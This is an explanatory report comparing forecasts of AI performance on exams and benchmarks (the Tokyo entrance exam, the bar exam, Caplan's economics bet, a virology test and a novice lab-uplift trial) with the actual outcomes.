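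Respondents who were asked to name years expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, but Alexander dates this to 2021. Respondents were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022. It had not done so when Alexander wrote in 2023, and this was the only forecast he found made with 90% confidence that had already failed.

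The pattern has exceptions. Phone banking and translation are language tasks, and neither grader thought AI had matched the human standard by early 2023, although the respondents had expected it to by then. Poker is a game, and AI beat leading players in 2019, the year the respondents had predicted.

The evidence about robotics is also thinner than the summary suggests. The list has three robot tasks: folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, and beating the fastest runners over five kilometers. Respondents expected the first in 2021 or 2022 but the other two around 2026, so only laundry was overdue when Alexander and Levermore graded the forecasts.

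Several of the game tasks had conditions that made them much harder than winning. The Go task required a system to train on only as many games as a human champion plays in a lifetime, and the StarCraft task required it to play from a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in 2019 but did not meet that condition. Laboratories had little commercial reason to work on such restricted versions, so a task that was feasible by the surveys' definition may remain undone because nobody tried it.

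Exam-like tasks are mostly on the language side of this divide, so forecasts that are accurate on average across the whole list can still be too late for exams.

### How the forecasts moved between surveys

AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical between rounds, including those about tasks AI had already managed. This let Alexander check whether the 2022 respondents knew what AI could already do.

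The AI researchers surveyed often predicted future dates for tasks that AI had already done. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though it had done so in 2019. They gave 2025 as the date for sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups and for writing simple Python programs, though by one estimate AI had done both in 2021. Some respondents may have assumed that any task on the list must still be unsolved, and so read the question as asking for something harder.

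ChatGPT provides a fairer test because it came out after the survey. Alexander's judges decided that it could do five of the tasks, including all three kinds of factual question. The 2022 respondents had expected these five to take 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. Including tasks done before the survey, AI had managed nine by mid-2023, all earlier than expected. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. The order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

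These results suggest that the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck. Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever the year. They might say in both 2016 and 2022, for example, that a fairly hard task is about six years away. If AI manages it in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five, though respondents reasoned the same way both times.

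Between 2016 and 2022, forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years later if people had always given the same waiting time, and not at all if people had held to a fixed date. The exam-like tasks varied widely. The date moved one year later for open-ended factual questions, two years later for the essay, and five and a half years later for simple factual questions, but it moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam.

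*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that went back to people who had answered in 2016. Respondents now expected AI to do many tasks sooner, and put an AI-written bestseller at 2034, at least 15 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. But the forecast for machines that surpass people at every task moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

The 2023 survey was run about 11 months after the release of ChatGPT and 14 months after the previous round. The forecast date for machines that do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year earlier.

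For most individual tasks, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Grace and colleagues tested the change for each task, using responses from people who were asked to answer in years. Seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. Estimates fell by about 5 years for questions without a definite answer and by about 2.3 years for open-ended factual questions. The falls for the essay (1.2 years) and the Putnam (2.9 years) could have been due to chance.

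By Alexander's grading, AI could already do the first three of these tasks when the 2023 survey went out, so the right answer for them was zero years. The researchers' forecasts had moved in the right direction, but 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared still had later forecast dates than in the first survey, in 2016.

### The OECD's literacy and numeracy tests

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked experts about a real test, its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The test measures how well adults in dozens of countries read and use numbers, with questions based on everyday material such as notices, web pages, price lists and charts.

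In 2016 the OECD gave the questions to 11 computer scientists and asked them to judge whether AI could answer each one. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) describes the exercise. The OECD repeated it in 2021 and published the results as *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Eleven experts took part in the second round, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined them for numeracy. The experts had to consider what developers could achieve in less than a year with no more than $1 million, so, as in the AI Impacts surveys, a system did not have to exist already.

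| Test | Share AI could answer in 2021, according to the experts | Projection for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy | about 80% | all or nearly all |
| Numeracy | about two-thirds | all or nearly all |

The literacy figure had been about 55% in 2016, so the experts saw a large improvement in five years. On numeracy they disagreed sharply. Those who pictured a collection of programs, each built for one type of question, thought AI could already do most of the test, while those who pictured one system that could handle every question thought it could do far less. The OECD brought in the four specialists partly to settle this, and had to describe more exactly what kind of system it meant.

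The projections for 2026 look right, although the evidence is indirect. The OECD keeps most of the questions confidential, so developers do not report scores on them as they do for MMLU and MATH. But PIAAC's questions are far easier than the competition problems in MATH, on which the best reported score had reached about 97% by mid-2025. The main extra difficulty is that many PIAAC questions require interpreting a chart or picture.

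The OECD's experts projected a nearly perfect score in the same year that Hypermind's crowd expected a MATH score of only 52% by 2025. The experts were forecasting results on an easier test and started from a much higher estimate of what AI could do. A forecast as high as theirs could also hardly be too low, so the comparison does not show that they were better forecasters.

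## Public predictions about particular examinations

Outside the surveys, three well-known public predictions about university and professional exams erred in different directions. A Japanese research project's target date for passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam came years before any AI system passed it. Two legal scholars thought a language model might pass the US bar exam within 18 months, and one passed in less than three. An economist bet that AI would still not earn top marks on his exams in 2029, but by April 2023 he expected to lose.

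### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project in 2011, directed by Noriko Arai. "Todai" is the Japanese nickname for the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was mainly a collection of software. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) says the project aimed to score highly by 2016 on the National Center Test, a standardized exam for applicants to universities across Japan, and to pass the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam in 2021, meaning by the end of the fiscal year in March 2022.

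A target is weaker evidence of what people expect than a forecast, because a team can aim for something it thinks is unlikely. Fortune (2013) reported that Arai wanted to see how far AI could go in the near future, and according to a Government of Japan (2016) interview with her, passing the exam was not the ultimate goal. The institute also hoped that one demanding task would reunite a research field that had splintered since the 1980s. The target therefore shows what the institute considered worth attempting in ten years, but is little evidence of how likely success was.

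The software never came close to the score it needed. In its fourth mock exam, in 2016, it scored 525 out of 950, or 55%, while the university required at least 80% on the National Center Test, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). The score was 14 points higher than in 2015, but students had also improved, so the software's standing among them fell slightly. *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) gives its standing as 57.1 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the scores followed a bell curve, the software did better than about three-quarters of the students. It did much better in physics than the year before and worse in mathematics.

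In November 2016 the team gave up on the exam. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was poor at questions that required the "ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The scores supported her view. Gaining 14 points a year, the software would have needed another 17 years to reach 80% on the mock test, and it would still have had to pass the university's own exam after that.

Language models eventually passed the University of Tokyo exam using a different approach. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has given OpenAI's models the exam each year since 2024. The table uses the results in Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*.

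| Exam year | OpenAI model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Below the minimum passing score |
| 2025 | o1 | Above the passing score |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 452 of 550 in humanities and 503 of 550 in science |

ChatGPT scored higher than both of the top human entrants in 2026, who scored 434 in humanities and 453 in science. Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large cram school, marked the written answers. The university's examiners did not take part.

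A second test makes the 2026 pass hard to dispute. The cram school Toshin gave the university's exam to three models on the days that students sat it, before answers could spread online. Its staff marked the answers using a scheme they wrote the same day. Toshin's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80% in both humanities and science. The usual pass line is about 60% of the combined marks for the nationwide test and the university's exam. Toshin's parent company sells AI-based teaching and LifePrompt is an AI business, so both had reason to want a striking result. But with a margin of 20 points, the models could still have passed under considerably stricter marking.

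The 2025 pass is less certain. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a LifePrompt official who said that ChatGPT had not come within range of passing "last year", which contradicts Kyodo's report. The official added that it took only two years to reach the top score, so he may have been thinking of 2024. ChatGPT was still weak at mathematics in 2025, when it got 38 of the 120 marks for science applicants, but it got all 120 a year later.

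The 2026 results still partly support Arai's complaint. ChatGPT earned only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, although Scott Alexander had judged that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023. Toshin found that the models had trouble reading diagrams and tended to summarize the historical sources in a question when the examiners wanted an argument in the terms of the course.

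The 2011 target was thus three or four years too early. The decision to stop in 2016 was right about the March 2022 deadline, since even GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after it, failed when LifePrompt tested it. Arai's remark about meaning described the systems of 2016, and it would have been wrong as a claim about a lasting limit on AI.

### The US bar exam

American lawyers must pass a bar exam before they can practise. Most states use a common version with multiple-choice questions, essays, and practical tasks such as drafting a memo. The multiple-choice part counts for half the score and has 200 questions, each with four options like the questions in MMLU. Most questions describe a small legal dispute. In one official sample, a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car, and a neighbour who did not see the accident offers to testify that the train always sounds its whistle there.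 The candidate must decide whether the court should allow her testimony, and on what ground.

Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave an official practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice part to GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models behind the first ChatGPT. With the best prompt they found, it scored 50.3%. The average student scores 68%, and roughly 58 to 62% is enough to pass in many states if the candidate does well on the other parts. GPT-3.5 was close to students on evidence (63% against 65%) but far behind on criminal law (35% against 71%). Training it further on 200 practice questions made it worse.

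Bommarito and Katz prompted the model to rank its three best answers, and the results gave them a second reason for optimism. The right answer was among the first two choices 71% of the time and among the first three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for guessing. They inferred that the model had often learned the relevant law but answered wrongly because of tricky wording.

The comparison with guessing makes the model look better than it was, however, because it includes the questions that GPT-3.5 had already got right. When its first choice was wrong, its second was right about 42% of the time (20.7 of the remaining 49.7 points), compared with 33% for picking one of the three remaining options at random. The model had some knowledge relevant to the questions it missed, but less than the 71% suggests.

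Bommarito and Katz based their forecast on these results, the history of similar problems and "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4. They called it "quite possible" that a model would pass the bar within "0-18 months", or by about the middle of 2024. On 15 March 2023, they and two colleagues published *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*.

The prediction was right, but it is hard to say how good it was. "Quite possible" could mean 30%, which would give a Brier score of 0.49, or 70%, which would give a much better 0.09. Bommarito and Katz had also heard something about GPT-4 before its release, so they were partly forecasting the results of an existing system. Forecasters who predicted MMLU scores in 2021 had no such information. Still, Bommarito and Katz had worked on related problems for two decades, were surprised by how well GPT-3.5 did, and drew the right conclusion from that.

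The people who predicted a pass also helped report it, so outside checks matter. According to *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, nobody had replicated the experiment, and OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. Without that information, outsiders cannot rule out that the model had seen some of the questions.

Most of the dispute concerns how GPT-4 ranked among human candidates. The 2023 paper's claim was a score near the 90th percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a re-analysis by Eric Martínez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and got much lower figures:

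| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| Original claim | near 90th |
| People who took the exam in July | 68th |
| Qualified attorneys | 45th |
| Qualified attorneys, written parts only | 15th |

Even these figures imply that GPT-4 passed, because it scored higher than 45% of qualified attorneys, all of whom had passed the exam. Martínez's work greatly weakens the claim that GPT-4 was among the best candidates, especially in writing, but does not contradict the 2022 prediction.

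### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT 31 out of 100 on his autumn 2022 labor economics midterm. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he compared ChatGPT to a very weak student at his university. Matthew Barnett, who wrote one of the Metaculus questions about MATH, thought the D was remarkable progress because ten years earlier AI could barely produce a coherent answer to an economics question, and he offered Caplan a bet.

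In *AI Bet!*, Caplan sets out the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. If not, Barnett owes Caplan $500, which he paid in advance in January 2023. Caplan marks the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an earlier one. This is a sensible safeguard, since Caplan has money at stake. Tabarrok does not seem hostile to AI, as he had told Caplan that existing systems could already beat most of their students.

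Caplan was confident because he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception.

After GPT-4 came out, a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same midterm. Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett ran his own test, tried to copy Caplan's strict marking, and gave GPT-4 a 66.

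| Exam | System | Marker | Score | Needed for an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor economics | ChatGPT | Caplan | 31 of 100 | 60 |
| Labor economics | GPT-4 | Caplan | 73 of 100 | 60 |
| Labor economics, separate attempt | GPT-4 | Barnett | 66 of 100 | 60 |
| Public policy | GPT-4 | Caplan | 74 of 90 | 50 |

The two GPT-4 attempts differed more on individual questions than in their total scores. On a true-or-false question about the returns to education, GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's test and got 4 out of 10, but answered "true" in Barnett's and got full marks. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet, which requires five good results out of six with no second attempts.

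Caplan at first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, which contained the model answers. He checked by giving it the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams to copy from. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that it got the highest mark in the class. Some readers complained that his marking rewarded his own political views. On a question about universal basic income, GPT-4 lost marks partly for missing that the "real point" of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. If the complaint is fair, the A is more impressive because it came from an unsympathetic marker.

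In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He had expected perhaps a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or 11%. His original view therefore implied a roughly 89% chance of winning his $500 bet, more than the 50% needed to justify betting at even money. After seeing GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

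The size of that reversal makes base-rate reasoning look worse than it was. Caplan told The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that he had won all 23 of his previously settled bets. Someone who is right 95% of the time should lose about one bet in 20, so one loss after 23 wins is roughly consistent with his own figure. A commenter on the original bet made the better objection that a person who always applies this rule will usually be right but will miss every technology that matters. Caplan could also have chosen a different base rate. New technologies in general may well usually disappoint, but scores on exam-style benchmarks had been rising quickly for two years when he made the bet.

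The bet still appears to be open, and two A grades do not meet its terms. But the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, and Barnett can choose the best one available at the time of the exams. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to the related questions listed on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*.

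### How much weight three famous cases can bear

The Todai Robot project disproves the claim that people always expect too little of AI on exams. It is much weaker evidence of how often they expect too much, and three cases would be too few to determine that even if they had been chosen at random.

Caplan's bet became famous because he had a perfect betting record and changed his mind within months. A correct prediction that AI would make modest progress on some other exam would have attracted little notice. Results can also differ greatly between examiners. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by an economist at the University of Rochester, reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his recent final exams. If Caplan had bet on those questions, GPT-4's score would have seemed to support his prediction.

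The bar exam and the Caplan bet are not independent cases, because GPT-4 settled the first and nearly settled the second. Both benchmark records of June 2023 also relied on GPT-4.

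## Expert forecasts of a virology test and of its practical meaning

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, later collected forecasts about AI and virology in two studies. In the first, most biologists and superforecasters expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, although at the time of the forecasts AI was at most a few months from doing so. In the second, which concerned a laboratory trial, most forecasters expected AI to help beginners far more than it did.

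### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, developed it with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it has 322 multiple-choice questions. Typically, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and identifies the likely cause. The researchers looked for problems that a web search would not solve because virologists learn the answers through practice or from colleagues.

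Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on the virology test's questions in their own areas, even with internet access. In April 2025, Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

A score of 22% for specialists seems low beside the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts on MMLU. Much of the difference probably comes from the marking. Several options can be correct, and a candidate earns credit only for choosing all of them and no others. If a question has five options and a candidate has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. For a candidate with an 85% chance on each option, it is 0.85⁵, or 44%. Under these assumptions, an advantage of 11 percentage points on single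 options would double the score.

Unlike MMLU, the test still leaves room for higher scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts leading models at about 52%. Scores from different reports are not always comparable, because many questions include images and some developers leave those out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions and gives an expert score of 21.1% on them. It also counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322.

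### A forecast about the present

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median answer was after 2030. Most of the specialists' answers about this and other AI capabilities fell between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

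Nobody had yet measured how well such a team would do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers set the human baseline after collecting the forecasts and found that AI had already reached it. The model was o3, and the result dates from April 2025. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, so the result came within about two months of the survey's end and more than five years earlier than the forecasters had predicted.

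The models available before the survey were already strong:

| Date | Event | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases an improved version | 33.6% |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Forecasters answer the survey | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 43.8% |

A publicly available model had therefore passed the average specialist's score of 22.1% six months before the survey began. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, adds that GPT-4o, another model from the first half of 2024, matched the median virologist. These results did not settle the question, because beating the best of five teams was harder than beating the average individual, but they left little to predict.

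A forecaster who had known the scores could have estimated the date by extrapolating the trend. Anthropic's model gained 6.7 points in the four months to October 2024. At that rate, a model would gain the remaining 10.2 points and reach o3's score of 43.8% in about six months, which is April 2025. The exact match with the actual date is luck, since the trend rests on two scores from one company. But even a much slower rate would have given a date well before 2031, because progress would have had to slow to about a twelfth of its recent speed for models to take that long.

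Most of the error thus came from forecasters' ignorance of the present, and some of that ignorance may have been about human performance on the test rather than AI performance. A forecaster who expected a top team to answer 80% of the questions correctly could have judged language models accurately and still chosen a date in the 2030s. The published summaries don't include the scores that forecasters expected from the team, so it is impossible to tell how much of the error came from misjudging the team and how much from misjudging AI.

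The forecasters could not easily have looked up the answer. According to TIME, while they were answering, they did not know that SecureBio was testing AI systems on the VCT. Chow reported that the test's developers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and that xAI had acknowledged the work in a policy document in February 2025. Some company employees therefore knew much more than the forecasters, as had happened with GPT-4's MMLU score in 2022.

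The choice of participants may also have affected the forecasts. The specialists came from molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity research groups and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were well placed to judge how difficult the questions were, but the date they were forecasting depended at least as much on how good language models had become. The superforecasters made the same error, giving dates around 2030 or later.

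### What the forecasters thought the score would mean

Williams and colleagues asked about the VCT to learn how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the top team on the VCT.

The specialists also considered a case in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to do the practical work of making a virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the estimate for a good score on written questions. This is odd because practical success by non-experts would be much more direct evidence of danger. The difference may be noise in a sample of 46, or it may be because the survey asked people to imagine that the test result arrived by early 2026. Anyone who had expected it in the 2030s would have had to conclude that AI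 in general was advancing much faster than they thought, and might have raised their estimate.

In forecasting a fivefold increase, the experts assumed that a high score on the test would be good evidence of what AI could help people do. A trial a few months later tested part of that assumption.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could use both. Participants worked alone on standard laboratory tasks for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three of the core tasks.

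The AI group in the trial had access to the leading models of the time, with their safety filters turned off. These included o3, the model that had matched the top team of virologists.

In the AI group, 4 of the 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

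Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably did not have a large effect, though a modest benefit remains plausible.

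### Who came closest

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The table also shows the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

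| | Internet only | With AI | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences and ratios in the table are calculated from the group medians, so they may not match what a typical member of each group expected.

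The superforecasters were closest on both success rates. Their forecast was nearly right for the internet group but too high for the AI group. If the true success rate with AI had been the 16% they predicted, about 12 of the 77 people should have succeeded, and there was only about a 0.4% chance that four or fewer would. The median for all forecasters implied about 21 successes.

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, the smallest proportional increase in the table, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. In percentage points, though, the two groups expected almost the same benefit. The superforecasters' lead therefore comes mostly from knowing how rarely beginners succeed at difficult work, and is weaker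 evidence that they understood AI better.

The groups might also rank differently in another sample. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, and virologists with everyone else, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

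Stronger evidence comes from the 15 people who forecast most accurately across 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. A random selection of 15 from the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

In the XPT, the superforecasters' lower expectations had made them less accurate than AI experts on academic benchmarks, but here low expectations helped them. A group that usually predicts less change will look skilled when little changes, so one trial cannot show that their success came from forecasting skill.

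### A high score and a small effect

Across the two studies, forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the written test and overestimated its value to people in a laboratory. One reason is that the test and the trial measure different things. In the VCT, a model receives an expert's complete description of a problem and chooses among options. In the trial, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice was sound, and carry it out.

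*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a case between the two, in which beginners worked with AI on written biology tasks for up to 13 hours and did no laboratory work. The beginners improved substantially and beat experts on several tests, but the models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help. Evidently, people can leave some of a model's ability unused even when they don't have to handle equipment.

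The laboratory trial showed similar signs. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image, although many VCT questions depend on images. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed on the one task for which Hong and colleagues could test this, so more practice with the tools was not an obvious remedy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

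The models' mistakes also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes a reanalysis from November 2026 in which researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, including on planning that required no manual skill. Such mistakes are consistent with o3's high rank among virologists on the VCT, because it still got more than half of the questions wrong.

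Comparing the two sets of forecasts has limits. One survey asked for a date and the other for success rates. Forecasters in the first survey did not know how good the models were. By the time of the second, the VCT scores were public and may have led some people to expect too much of AI in the laboratory. Each study also provides only one outcome.

The error about the trial may have little to do with AI in particular. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. The forecasters also overestimated how well the internet group, which had no AI, would do. Their median forecast was 12%, and the result was 6.6%. The team that designed the trial had consulted experts and run a pilot, but still expected about three times as many successes in that group as there were.

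Forecasts of practical effects are also harder to learn from. Researchers can run a written test on a new model soon after its release, but a trial like this one takes months. One of the trial's researchers, in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted four new leading models released during the trial. He found predictions recorded beforehand useful because they showed how much the result should change people's minds.

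### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey about the trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The starting figure of 0.3% equals the baseline in the study by Williams and colleagues, whose specialists had said that the risk would be five times higher if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by April 2025, yet participants in the survey about the trial, which took place later that year, gave an estimate no higher than that baseline. The comparison is rough, because the participants and the definition of an outbreak differed, and AI companies had added some safeguards in the meantime. Still, it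 suggests that a score on a written test alarms people less once a model has achieved it than when they imagine it.

Forecasters seem to give more weight to practical results. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. For a trial in which half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% the specialists gave for a similar case in the earlier study.

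Few forecasters expect such results soon. After learning the trial's outcome, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that chance alone could easily move the result by 3 percentage points in a group of 77.

In the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes that the researchers found in the 2025 conversations, and they handled badly worded questions better. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the study could find a larger benefit than the forecasters predicted.

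Another trial of the same size would probably not detect the predicted improvement. Hong and colleagues calculated that theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the internet group stayed at 6.6% and the AI group rose to the predicted 11%, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.75, which is less than a doubling.

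## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 were within 20 points of the actual score, and some were too high. Forecasts for 2026 and later were again mostly too low, and AI systems exceeded a few of them within weeks.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed AI Digest's readers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. Eli Lifland, whose MATH and MMLU forecasts in the Hypermind contest had been far too low, was one of the organizers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after unusable entries were removed. All the questions were optional.

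The organizers recruited through Twitter, their mailing list and their own networks, so respondents were mostly people who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

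Respondents predicted the best score on five benchmarks. Only FrontierMath is exam-style. It consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In the other four, an AI system has to do a job on a computer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
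| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

A RE-Bench score, which is not a percentage, is 0 if a system does not improve on the program it starts with and 1 if it matches a solution written by human experts.

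The largest error, on Cybench, was partly the organizers' fault. They told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the true record would have produced a forecast of 72% and reduced the error from 20 points to 10. Based on explanations that some respondents left, Epoch AI suggests that the forecast was also too low because many had not extrapolated from past scores and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

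Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that companies trained their models with this benchmark in mind and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the record stopped near 81%. Errors in the questions do not seem to explain it, since the models Epoch tested had, between them, solved 87% of the problems.

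Two of the outcomes are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from a run on only five of the seven problems, and other leading models of late 2025 might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 24.5% and the 72.6% are scores on different versions of the test.

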